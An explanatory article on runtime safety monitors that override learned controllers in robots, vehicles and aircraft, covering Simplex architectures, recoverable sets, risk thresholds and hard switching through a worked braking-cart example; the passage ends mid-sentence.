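# Safety monitors that override a learned controller: hard switching and smooth blending

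## What is a safety monitor that can override a learned controller?

A safety monitor is a component that watches another controller as it runs and takes over some or all control when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. Engineers add one when the main controller is useful but nobody can prove it safe. The main controller may be a human pilot, a large piece of conventional software or, increasingly, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft.

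A *safety filter* has four parts. Two are policies, which are rules that turn the machine's current state into a command. The *nominal policy* is the controller that does the job, such as flying the route or driving the car. The *backup policy* is a simpler controller that engineers trust to keep the machine safe, for example by braking to a stop or returning an aircraft to level flight. The *safety monitor* reads the state and the nominal policy's proposed command, and estimates how close the machine is to danger. The *rule of intervention* determines whether the motors or control surfaces receive the nominal command, the backup command or something in between. Safety filters are also called runtime assurance or, in work on reinforcement learning, shields.

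Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the nominal policy was a person. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used the aircraft's state, a terrain map and one manoeuvre that engineers had checked beforehand, without any model of the pilot.

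### Why supervise at run time

It would be better to prove a controller safe before switching it on, but for neural networks this is still mostly not possible. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call the verification of such networks an open problem, after seven annual contests between programs that attempt it. In one kind of contest problem, a program has a limited time to prove that a network gives the same label to every picture that differs from a given one by less than some small amount, or to find a counterexample.

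A controller is harder to verify because its output changes its next input. The steering command moves the car, the network then receives the new position, and a proof has to cover the whole chain, including the physics. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present a method for this problem that improves on earlier ones. They still name scale as the central obstacle, because the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous machines.

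Testing cannot show that a learned controller meets a strict safety standard. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation requires evidence about every failure more likely than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

The backup policy avoids much of this difficulty because its task is simple. It doesn't have to reach a destination, save fuel or keep passengers comfortable. Full braking, for example, is one fixed command, and engineers can calculate its effect with basic physics. The safety proof then covers only the backup, the monitor and the intervention rule. Because it doesn't depend on the nominal policy, it gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating it. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter should add confidence to a controller that already deserves some,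 rather than justify running any controller at all.

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) complain that both the original papers on this design and many recent ones assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule. They point out that the promised guarantee does not hold without verification. Verifying even a simple controller can be hard, because the proof has to cover unlimited time and its approximations accumulate. An alternative is to check the backup's plan instead of the backup itself. Before each decision, the monitor simulates the escape that the backup proposes. If it finds no new safe escape, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. The backup can then be a black box, provided that the simulation is accurate.

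### Where the idea came from

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed at Carnegie Mellon University and described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). They were concerned with factories, not learned controllers. Plants ran on old control software because any change might stop production, and the paper describes one manager who refused a tested improvement for that reason. The usual protection against faults, running copies of a program and taking a majority vote, made the upgrade problem worse. Upgrading a minority of the copies had no effect because the old ones outvoted them, while upgrading the majority meant that faulty output from a bug in the new version would win the vote.

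Simplex let new software run while a trusted "safety unit" monitored it and could take back control. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, even if the changes contained bugs. They reported that the audience could improve the balancing but never make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the architecture to a machine that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing.

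Sha later summarized the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity", and explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. The program has a fast sorting routine that is too intricate to verify and a slow one that is proven correct. The fast routine rearranges the list, and the program then checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails or time runs out, the program falls back on the slow routine, so the output is always correct and usually quick.

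In control, unlike in sorting, there is often no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha therefore proposes checking the state the command would lead to, and allowing the command if the simple controller could still cope with that state. In his reading, the Boeing 777 works on this principle, since its sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range of conditions that a second controller, built on the long-used control laws of the 747, can stabilise.

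A similar device came to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a shield around a learning agent, adapting an earlier proposal by Bloem and others for enforcing safety rules on a running system. They compute the shield before training starts, using a safety rule and a rough, cautious model of how the environment responds. The rule is written in a formal language that can express order and duration, such as "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds". The computation treats safety as a game against the environment and keeps only moves after which the environment cannot force a violation. The shield can be placed before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces any action that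 would break the rule. In both positions it forbids only actions that could endanger safety, which Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference.

### Safe now, and still recoverable

A machine can be undamaged but already unable to avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer stop in time. A monitor that waits for the first sign of damage would act too late. It has to test whether the backup policy could still keep the machine safe from its current state, or from the state the next command would put it in. The states that pass this test form the *recoverable set*.

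*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the set of recoverable states in a form that a computer can check. A state is recoverable if running the backup policy from it for a fixed time keeps the machine out of danger throughout and leaves it in a terminal set, a region where the backup policy is known to be able to keep the machine indefinitely. For a car, the terminal set might be all states in which it is standing still, clear of obstacles. Because the run must end in the terminal set, a simulation of a few seconds supports a safety guarantee with no time limit.

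Hobbs and colleagues and van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, both work through a simple case, a vehicle moving in a straight line towards an obstacle. Here the vehicle is a cart on a track, with position x in metres and velocity v in metres per second. The obstacle is a wall at x = 0, and the cart is on the negative side, so the distance left is −x. The controller chooses only the acceleration, between −1 and +1 m/s². The nominal policy, which stands in for a very bad learned policy, always accelerates towards the wall at +1 m/s². The backup policy always applies −1 m/s², which is full braking.

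At speed v, full braking stops the cart in v²/2 metres. Subtract that from the distance left and the result is the *safety margin*:

- if v is positive, margin = −(x + v²/2);
- otherwise, margin = −x.

In the first case, the cart is moving toward the wall, and the margin is the distance that would remain if it braked fully from this instant until it stopped. In the second, the cart is standing still or moving away, and the margin is its current distance from the wall. At x = −10 m and v = 4 m/s, the cart is 10 m from the wall and needs 8 m to stop, so the margin is 2 m.

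If the cart is moving at 5 m/s at the same spot, ten metres from the wall, it needs 12.5 m to brake. The margin is −2.5 m, so no command within the cart's limits can prevent the crash. The highest speed from which it can stop within ten metres is the square root of 20, about 4.47 m/s.

Recoverability depends on the backup as well as on the machine. If the cart's backup brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the cart needs 16 m to stop from 4 m/s, so a state with a 2 m margin under full braking is no longer recoverable. Full braking is the best this cart can do, so it gives the largest possible recoverable set, but backups are seldom the best a machine can do. A car may be able to swerve, but if its backup can only brake, its filter will intervene in situations that a better driver would have handled. Kim and colleagues trace much of the excess caution in these systems to judging safety by what the backup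 could do, when the nominal policy might have stayed safe by itself.

### Staying inside

A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside it stays inside from then on. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller. For example, while the cart moves towards the wall at speed v with acceleration u, its margin changes at the rate −v(1 + u). Under the backup policy, u is −1 and the rate is zero, because the cart's braking distance shrinks as fast as its distance to the wall. Once the cart has stopped, the same command pushes it away from the wall and the margin grows. The set of states with a margin of zero or more is therefore forward invariant under the backup policy. Under the nominal policy, u is +1 and the rate is −2v, so a cart at the edge of the set leaves it at once if it is moving towards the wall.

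Under suitable smoothness conditions, a set of this kind is forward invariant exactly when the margin is not falling at any point on the set's edge, where the margin equals zero. This is Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues use.

A safety filter makes the recoverable set forward invariant, so the combined system never leaves the set once inside it, whatever the nominal policy does. The simplest version, which Hobbs and colleagues give as a short algorithm, repeats one check many times a second. In the cart example, the check runs ten times a second, and the cart starts at x = −10 with v = 4.

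In the first cycle, the sensors report the state and the nominal policy proposes +1. The monitor calculates that this command would take the cart to x = −9.595 and v = 4.1 in a tenth of a second, with a margin of 1.19. Because the margin is positive, the command passes unchanged. In the second cycle, the nominal policy proposes +1 again, and the command passes with a predicted margin of 0.36. In the third, the predicted margin for +1 is −0.49, which means the cart would no longer be able to stop before the wall. The intervention rule therefore discards the command and sends −1 to the motor. Braking holds the margin at 0.36, and if the cart keeps braking, it will stop 36 cm from the wall.

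The general proof works the same way. In each cycle, the monitor passes the nominal command through if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise the monitor sends the backup command, which leads from a recoverable state only to other recoverable states. The proof assumes that the machine starts in a recoverable state and that the model of the machine is correct. The cart's margin also has an exact formula, whereas most monitors have to simulate the backup or estimate the risk from data.

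In the third cycle the filter replaced the nominal command outright, but that is only one of three rules in common use:

- *Hard switching* replaces the nominal command entirely by the backup command once the margin or the risk crosses the threshold.
- *Blending* executes a weighted average of the two commands and gives the backup a larger share as the risk rises.
- A *smallest-correction filter* solves an optimization problem in each cycle to find the safe command closest to the nominal one, and executes that.

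## How is risk estimated, and where is the threshold set?

A safety monitor reduces the machine's situation to a number and compares it with a threshold. The cart's safety margin has an exact formula, but most machines have no such formula, so engineers compute a margin function in advance from a model, simulate the backup policy during operation, train a network to predict failure, or sort situations into a few risk levels. The right choice depends largely on how much they know about the machine.

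### Margins from a model

A *Lyapunov function* measures how far a system is from a target state, and its value never rises while a suitable backup policy is in control. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, use one to monitor four learning controllers: for a pole balanced on a cart, insulin dosing, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged robot. The backup is a simple rule that pushes the machine back towards the target, and the margin is

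margin = 1 − sᵀPs.

Here s lists the deviations from the target, such as errors in position, speed and angle, and P is a matrix of weights that a solver finds from a linear model of the machine. The margin is 1 at the target and 0 on the surface of an ellipsoid around it. If the model is right, a machine inside the ellipsoid stays inside under the backup controller. Each check takes only a few multiplications, but the method requires a fixed target and a model that is accurate around it. The ellipsoid also rarely fills the whole recoverable set, which for the cart has a parabolic edge.

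*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* aims at the whole set. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in failures, such as the distance to a wall. The reachability value V of a state is the lowest h the machine will meet if it takes the best possible actions from then on. For the cart, the best action is full braking and the lowest h is the distance left when it stops, so V is exactly the safety margin. For other machines, a computer can find V by repeatedly applying an equation that Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give as

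V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where f(x, u) is the state that follows x under command u. The value of a state is thus its own h or the value of the best state it can reach next, whichever is lower.

The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the cart, with two variables, needs 10,000 points, while a quadrotor with 12 needs 10²⁴. Tabbara and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate V, along with a backup policy. This makes systems with more variables feasible but loses the guarantee, because the network may assign a positive value to a state from which the backup policy will crash.

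A *barrier function* is also positive in safe states, but the monitor uses it to limit how fast the margin may shrink. One common rule lets the margin h fall at a rate of at most k × h, so the permitted rate drops to zero at the edge. If the cart is moving at 4 m/s with a margin of 2 m, and k is 0.5 per second, the margin may fall at no more than 1 m/s. The margin changes at the rate −v(1 + u), where u is the acceleration, so u can be no higher than −0.75 m/s² and the cart must already brake with at least three quarters of full force.

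The rule works only if some available command always satisfies it. Cao and colleagues tested a barrier filter with k = 0.5 and found that it often had no solution near the boundary. Their h was the distance to each limit, with no allowance for stopping distance. They add that more tuning might have improved the filter's performance.

### Simulating ahead

A monitor can also compute the margin on demand. It predicts the state that the nominal command would produce, simulates the backup from there and takes the lowest margin along the simulated path. The simulator must be accurate and finish before the next command is due. It must also simulate far enough ahead. A cart at 4.1 m/s needs 4.1 seconds to stop, so a three-second simulation would end with the cart still rolling towards the wall.

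*RAYA* (2026) replaces this simulation with a learned model. The model uses signals available on the robot to predict the lowest margin the robot will reach during a fixed-length recovery.

The monitor in *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) predicts only one step ahead. For an inverted pendulum, it predicts the next angle from the current angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration, and the backup takes over if the prediction exceeds a threshold. Because the monitor never simulates the recovery, the threshold has to be low enough that the backup can still recover. Haroon and colleagues set the pendulum's threshold 1.9 degrees below the angle at which the backup would demand more force than the motor can deliver. They also prove that, under a certain condition, the backup never increases a Lyapunov function of the linearised machine while it stays within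 the motor's limits. Three of their machines meet this condition, but a 12-variable quadrotor does not, so they rely on experiments for that one.

### Predicting failure from experience

There is no convenient formula for when a stack of blocks will topple as a robot handles it. For such tasks, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the risk of a future violation from the current state and a proposed command. The backup takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

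The critic estimates a discounted probability:

risk = sum over future steps t of γᵗ × (probability of a violation at step t).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes violations further in the future count for less. If γ is 1, the risk is the probability of ever having a violation, because each run ends at the first one. If γ is 0.9, a certain crash 20 steps away scores 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 would not react until the crash was 15 steps away. The warning time therefore depends on both the discount factor and the threshold.

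Training needs recorded failures but no physical model. A step with a violation has a risk of 1, and any other step has γ times the expected risk of the next one, so risk spreads backwards from recorded failures to the steps that led to them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected failures on purpose, for example by steering simulated robots into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm pulls a block out of a group, they normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps. The method still worked well with 1,000 but did worse with fewer.

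In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. On a surgical robot, it was three times better. In most tasks, the backup was already active when violations occurred, so the critic had detected the risk, but either too late or without the backup being able to prevent the violation.

This critic predicts what will happen if the current combination of nominal and backup policies stays in use, whereas a margin describes what the backup could still achieve. The critic's estimates can therefore become outdated as the nominal policy learns, and Thananjeyan and colleagues keep training the critic during operation.

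Later critics give more warning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports one that predicts a robot's failures about 30 steps ahead on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 for an earlier predictor called SafeFall. The two are similarly accurate in most cases, so the extra warning does not come from a general increase in false alarms.

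A score between 0 and 1 may not be a real probability, so a threshold of 0.1 does not necessarily correspond to a 10% risk. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that many critics learn substitute values that are not calibrated against the true chance of staying safe, which can make the controller too cautious.

A critic also produces a risk estimate for situations unlike its training data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) adds a second output that estimates how little evidence supports the first. The backup takes over if either the risk or this uncertainty is too high. A robot arm learned to insert a USB connector in three sessions of three hours each. It averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 35 for an ordinary critic with the same backup, and its final success rate was 83% instead of 68%. With only the risk threshold, the new monitor averaged 32 unsafe events, so most of the reduction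 came from the uncertainty threshold.

The monitor was less reliable when the surroundings changed. With distracting objects and a different cable layout, it flagged only 57% of the unsafe runs, though it passed 91% of the safe ones. Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee because both the critic and the backup come from limited data.

### Graded risk levels

Some monitors sort risk into a few named levels instead of using a continuous score. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes one for robots that share a workspace with people. It checks the distance to the person, the robot's speed and the contact force against fixed limits, and also reads an emergency signal. Each level permits certain actions, and the monitor picks the mildest one permitted.

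| Risk level | Condition | Permitted actions | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No limit crossed | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Person within the stop distance, or contact force too high | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

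Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The proofs show that the monitor never takes a forbidden action, lets the robot continue unhindered only at the safe level, and always chooses the mildest permitted action. They apply to the program that runs, so errors can't enter by translating a verified design into code.

This design needs no model of the robot's motion, so the limits must encode all the knowledge about danger. Rashid leaves the installer to validate them. Every theorem would still hold if the installer set the stop distance to one centimetre. The monitor also checks each reading separately, without prediction. Ten metres from the wall, a cart at 1 m/s can stop with 9.5 m to spare and a cart at 4.4 m/s with only 0.32 m, but a distance limit gives the same result for both. A separate speed limit helps only if someone chose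 it with the stopping distance in mind. Rashid has so far run the monitor on seven example situations, without a physical robot or live sensors.

### Thresholds from the worst case

The threshold needs to be above zero because real monitors check at intervals, and the nominal policy can use up margin between checks. It could be zero if the margin were exact and the checks were continuous.

Suppose the cart moves at 4 m/s, the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the nominal policy accelerates at +1 m/s². At that acceleration, the margin falls at twice the current speed. The speed rises from 4 to 4.1 m/s before the next check, averaging 4.05 m/s, so the cart loses 2 × 4.05 × 0.1 = 0.81 m of margin. A monitor that uses only the current margin needs a threshold of at least 0.81 m at this speed.

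For any speed v and interval T, the margin lost between checks is 2vT + T². If an engineer instead chooses a threshold of 0.3 m, and the cart starts 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the margins at the first three checks are 2, 1.19 and 0.36 m, all above the threshold. At the fourth, the margin is −0.49 m and a crash is unavoidable.

The possible loss increases with speed and is 2.01 m at 10 m/s, so the threshold must either rise with speed or be fixed high enough for the cart's top speed. Checking twice as often roughly halves the loss, while delays increase it. If the brakes took another 0.2 seconds to respond and the cart kept accelerating meanwhile, the loss from 4 m/s would be 2.49 m. A monitor that tests the predicted next state has already subtracted the loss between checks, so it needs a reserve only for delays and for errors in its sensors and model.

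Barrier functions have the same problem. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) notes that meeting the barrier condition only at the moments of checking does not guarantee safety. It adds a term called the controller margin, which bounds the error that can build up between checks. A larger term requires stronger control action, so a loose bound makes the filter intervene more than necessary. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead limits how much the safety margin may change from one check to the next, and proves that the system then stays safe between checks too.

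### Thresholds from data

A worst-case calculation needs known limits on speed, acceleration and error. Without them, engineers can set the threshold from recorded or simulated runs. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task, and the resulting risk thresholds ranged from 0.44 for pulling a block from a stack to 0.65 for the USB connector task. Moving both the risk and the uncertainty threshold by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task.

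*Conformal prediction* adds a statistical guarantee to this kind of calibration. It relies on the fact that if a new run comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, but a poor one will cause many false alarms.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use the method to warn test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact handling is still uncertain. They simulated aircraft with randomly varied handling until 50 flights had exceeded a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g. For each of these flights, they used the sensor readings from 0.25 seconds before the limit to predict the state 0.25 seconds later. The score is low when that prediction is closer to the nearest unsafe earlier example than to the nearest safe one.

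To miss at most 10% of unsafe flights, the threshold is set at the 46th lowest of the scores from 50 unsafe flights. A new unsafe flight's score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among them, and only five are above the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 5/51, or 9.8%. Feldman and colleagues trained ten such monitors and tested them on 500 simulated flights, and the miss rate stayed within the limit.

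With only 50 unsafe runs, even a threshold set at the highest of their scores leaves a miss rate of up to 1/51, about 2%. To guarantee at most one miss in 10,000 hazards, the engineers would need 9,999 unsafe runs, which they may be able to generate in a simulator but not with a real aircraft.

The choice of calibration runs determines which kind of error the guarantee covers. Feldman and colleagues calibrate on unsafe runs, which limits misses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by models that combine vision and language, calibrates on successful runs. Its threshold varies during a task and limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm. Successful runs are much easier to collect, but this guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

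Conformal prediction can also correct a learned margin. Tabbara and colleagues sample states, run the learned backup from each and record how much the network overestimated the margin. If the overestimate is at most 0.5 m in 95% of cases, they subtract 0.5 m from every later estimate and switch to the backup when the corrected value reaches zero. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a threshold on predicted failure probability in a similar way. In its bottle-handling task, a fallback controller takes over if any of the robot's next few movements is too likely to cause a spill.

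All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and a monitor can break that assumption by intervening. Tabbara and colleagues collect their data with an uncorrected threshold. The corrected threshold triggers the switch earlier, which takes the machine through different states. They therefore add a second calibration that runs the finished system from new starting points and measures the lowest margin over each whole run. The result holds on average over the starting points, so particular situations can be much riskier.

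### Learning when to switch

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch to the backup. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) does this for a simulated six-rotor drone that must stay within a box of airspace. The backup turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission, so the monitor can intervene only once. Without a monitor, the drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights in the simulation's random winds.

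The monitor's reward is −1 if the drone leaves the box, −α if the monitor opens the parachute and 0 otherwise. The number α works as an indirect threshold. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside and later penalties count as much as immediate ones, the best rule is to open it when p, the chance of leaving, exceeds α. This is because carrying on has an expected penalty of p, while opening the parachute has a penalty of α. With α at 0.1, the threshold is a 10% chance of leaving.

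Lazarus and colleagues wanted a switching rule that people could verify, so they used a weighted sum instead of a neural network. The sum combines the distances to the edges of the box, the drone's speed, the wind speed and a marker for whether the parachute is already open. Training failed at first because the monitor opened the parachute on every flight. Changing the amount of random exploration did not help, and they concluded that the random starting weights were the likely cause. They solved the problem by estimating the starting weights from flights supervised by a simpler rule, which opens the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

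Across a range of settings, the learned rule consistently achieved a better balance between parachute openings and flights that stayed inside the box than the fixed-distance rule did. It had an obvious advantage because the fixed distance ignores whether the drone is flying towards the edge or away from it. The comparison covered one simple mission in simulation, and the learned rule has no guarantee for winds outside its training.

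### Late and needless interventions

Even a monitor with low error rates will be wrong in most of its interventions if hazards are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a hazard, and the monitor catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. Over 10,000 decisions, it will almost always catch the one hazard, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. Only roughly 1% of its interventions will therefore be right.

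At ten checks per second, 10,000 decisions take about 17 minutes, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. False alarms tend to cluster, because consecutive checks assess nearly the same situation. Catching all hazards instead of 99% would hardly change the proportion of interventions that are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

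One remedy is to require two different warning signs before intervening. If two monitors had the error rates above and made their errors independently, both would raise a false alarm in only 0.01% of safe cases, and both would catch 98% of hazards. About half of their joint interventions would be right. Real monitors seldom err independently, but requiring two signs has still reduced false alarms in tests. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar camera images with one for erratic choices of action. Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds produced far fewer false alarms than accepting either, and still predicted 91% of failures. Where a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment, the paper suggests acting on either score, which gives earlier warnings and misses fewer failures.

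The consequences of a needless intervention depend on the backup. Braking briefly does little harm, but deploying a parachute ends the mission, and some false alarms have contributed to accidents. A late intervention may be useless. *RAYA* warns that a filter can react after recovery has become impossible when a machine's control forces are tightly limited.

Cao and colleagues measured how the threshold affects safety and performance. They trained controllers with five thresholds on the Lyapunov margin, from 0, where the backup takes over only at the edge of the ellipsoid, to 1, where the backup is always in control. They tested hard switching and their own blending method, AutoSafe, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the average return, a score for task performance, followed by the average number of safety violations during training.

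| Threshold | Quadrotor, hard switching | Quadrotor, blending | Four-legged robot, hard switching | Four-legged robot, blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 / 53.6 | 498 / 1.0 | 1,559 / 1.4 | 3,485 / 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 14 / 30.4 | 564 / 0.2 | 2,073 / 0.6 | 2,550 / 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 18 / 50.0 | 741 / 0 | 1,881 / 0.2 | 2,015 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 23 / 0 | 694 / 0 | 1,970 / 0 | 1,479 / 0 |
| 1 | 11 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 1,417 / 0 | 1,417 / 0 |

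The four-legged robot with blending shows the expected trade-off most clearly. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 prevented an average of one violation and reduced the return by about 40%. At 0.75, the robot was no safer than at 0.5 and performed only slightly better than the backup alone.

The quadrotor with blending did best at a threshold of 0.5, so a more cautious threshold improved both safety and performance up to that point. With hard switching, it hardly learned its task at any threshold, and its violations stopped only at 0.75. The violations at a threshold of 0 are consistent with the cart calculation, since a monitor that acts only at the edge leaves no margin for the next interval. Errors in the linear model could also have caused them.

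On the other two tasks, no setting led to any violations. With hard switching, the pole-balancing controller's return even rose from 385 to 431 as the threshold went from 0 to 0.75. Results also varied widely between training runs. The quadrotor's return of 143, for example, had a standard deviation of 297.

The same threshold leaves the nominal policy a smaller share of the ellipsoid's volume on machines with more state variables. At a threshold of 0.5, the region left to the nominal policy is 71% as wide as the full ellipsoid in every direction. That region is a quarter of the ellipsoid's volume for the pole on a cart, which has four state variables, and 1.6% for the quadrotor, which has twelve.

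The best threshold therefore has to be found separately for each machine. This affects how to read the paper's main comparison, in which AutoSafe has no violations on any task. An appendix gives 0 as the default threshold, but the comparison's numbers for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot match the results at 0.5. At 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each of these machines.

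## How does hard switching work, and what does it guarantee?

Under hard switching, the machine receives either the nominal command or the backup command in each cycle, never a mixture. The rule is

command = the nominal command, if it leads to a recoverable state; otherwise the backup command.

The nominal policy therefore has control only while a verified escape remains. Versions of the rule differ in how the monitor verifies the escape and how far ahead it looks. The *least-restrictive filter* compares the current margin with zero, *model predictive shielding* simulates one nominal step followed by the backup, and `gatekeeper` searches for the longest stretch of nominal control that can still be followed by a safe backup.

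### The safety argument

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proves the rule safe by induction, showing that if the machine is in a recoverable state now, it will be in one at the next step too. If the monitor passes the nominal command, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup takes over from the current state, which is recoverable. By definition, the backup can follow a path from there that avoids danger and ends in the terminal set. After one step, the rest of that path still leads safely to the terminal set, so the new state is recoverable as well. Once the machine is in the terminal set, the backup can keep it safe indefinitely.

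The argument would hold even if the nominal policy chose its commands at random. Bastani wants the nominal policy to act as often as possible, but guarantees only that the machine stays safe, so the machine may never finish its task.

The proof depends on a correct model. Bastani assumes that each command in a given state has exactly one known outcome and that the sensors locate obstacles accurately, although the machine needs no map in advance. If disturbances make the outcome uncertain, Hobbs and colleagues suggest simulating a region that contains every state the machine might reach, and accepting a command only if the backup works from all of them. They also note that ordinary simulations check only separate points along a path, so they could miss a brief violation between two points. They consider such checks good enough for most practical purposes, and shorter time steps or stricter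 limits can reduce the risk.

The backup must also be valid, meaning it has a terminal set it can provably stay in. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its terminal set may consist of circular holding patterns, while a spacecraft's may consist of safe orbits. A machine can have several backups, as long as at least one always works. Hobbs and colleagues mention a mid-air collision avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres. One popular approach in such systems is to wait until only one manoeuvre is still possible and start it just before it becomes impossible too.

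Finally, the checks must finish on time. Each of Bastani's checks takes time proportional to the number of simulated steps. If a check runs out of time, the monitor can count it as failed and use the backup, which is safe because the current state was already recoverable. A slow computer then makes the machine more cautious but no less safe, provided that the backup command is always ready on time. A wrong model or an invalid backup is more serious, because the monitor may then approve a command that leads to a state from which the backup cannot recover.

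### Switching at zero margin

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the least-restrictive filter, named for leaving the nominal policy in full control until the last possible moment. The filter uses the reachability value, which is the lowest margin the machine will meet if it takes the best possible actions from now on. The nominal policy has control while this value is positive. When the value reaches zero, the backup takes over and steers away from danger as strongly as it can.

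If monitoring is continuous, this version only has to check where the machine is, not the nominal command. A machine with a positive margin cannot lose all of it in an instant, so every command is safe for at least a very short time.

The cart starts at x = −10 m and v = 4 m/s, and its nominal policy accelerates at +1 m/s². After t seconds, its speed is 4 + t and its position is −10 + 4t + t²/2. Substituting these into the formula for the margin gives

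margin = 2 − 8t − t².

The margin reaches zero at t = √18 − 4, or about 0.24 seconds. The cart is then moving at about 4.24 m/s and needs 9 m to stop, which is exactly its distance from the wall. The backup brakes fully, which holds the margin at zero, so the backup stays in control until the cart stops. After another 4.24 seconds, the cart comes to rest just touching the wall.

The cart would hit the wall if the switch came at all late. If the monitor checked ten times a second, it would not switch until 0.3 seconds, and the cart would reach the wall at about 1 m/s. Even if the switch came a thousandth of a second late, the cart would hit the wall at about 0.13 m/s.

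Borquez and colleagues ran into this problem in a simulated rocket landing. The rocket had to reach a landing pad within one second, and their filter let the nominal controller run until the last moment when the pad was still reachable, then switched. The rocket ended slightly outside the pad. They attribute the miss to the simulation's time steps, which sometimes delayed the switch a little.

Despite its name, the least-restrictive filter can also change the nominal policy's command more than safety requires. When the cart's margin is zero, full braking is the only command that stops the margin from falling. But machines with several controls often have many safe commands at zero margin, some of them close to the nominal policy's command. The filter instead executes the backup's command, which is often extreme.

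A common remedy for the delay is to test the next state instead of the current one. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this for a parcel robot on a two-metre-wide sidewalk that must stay within one metre of its planned path. A learned controller steers, and a conventional path-following controller is the backup. The design requires a region, worked out in advance, in which the backup can stabilise the robot without exceeding the one-metre limit. If the learned controller's command would take the robot out of this region within one control period, the backup takes over and keeps control for a minimum time. In simulation, the combination stayed safe and performed about as well as established path-tracking methods.

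### One step ahead: model predictive shielding

A recoverable set worked out in advance has to cover every state the machine might enter. For a car in unfamiliar streets, it would also have to cover every possible arrangement of walls, buildings and trees, which quickly adds too many variables. Bastani's model predictive shielding avoids this by checking only the state that the machine is about to enter. In each cycle, the monitor goes through these steps:

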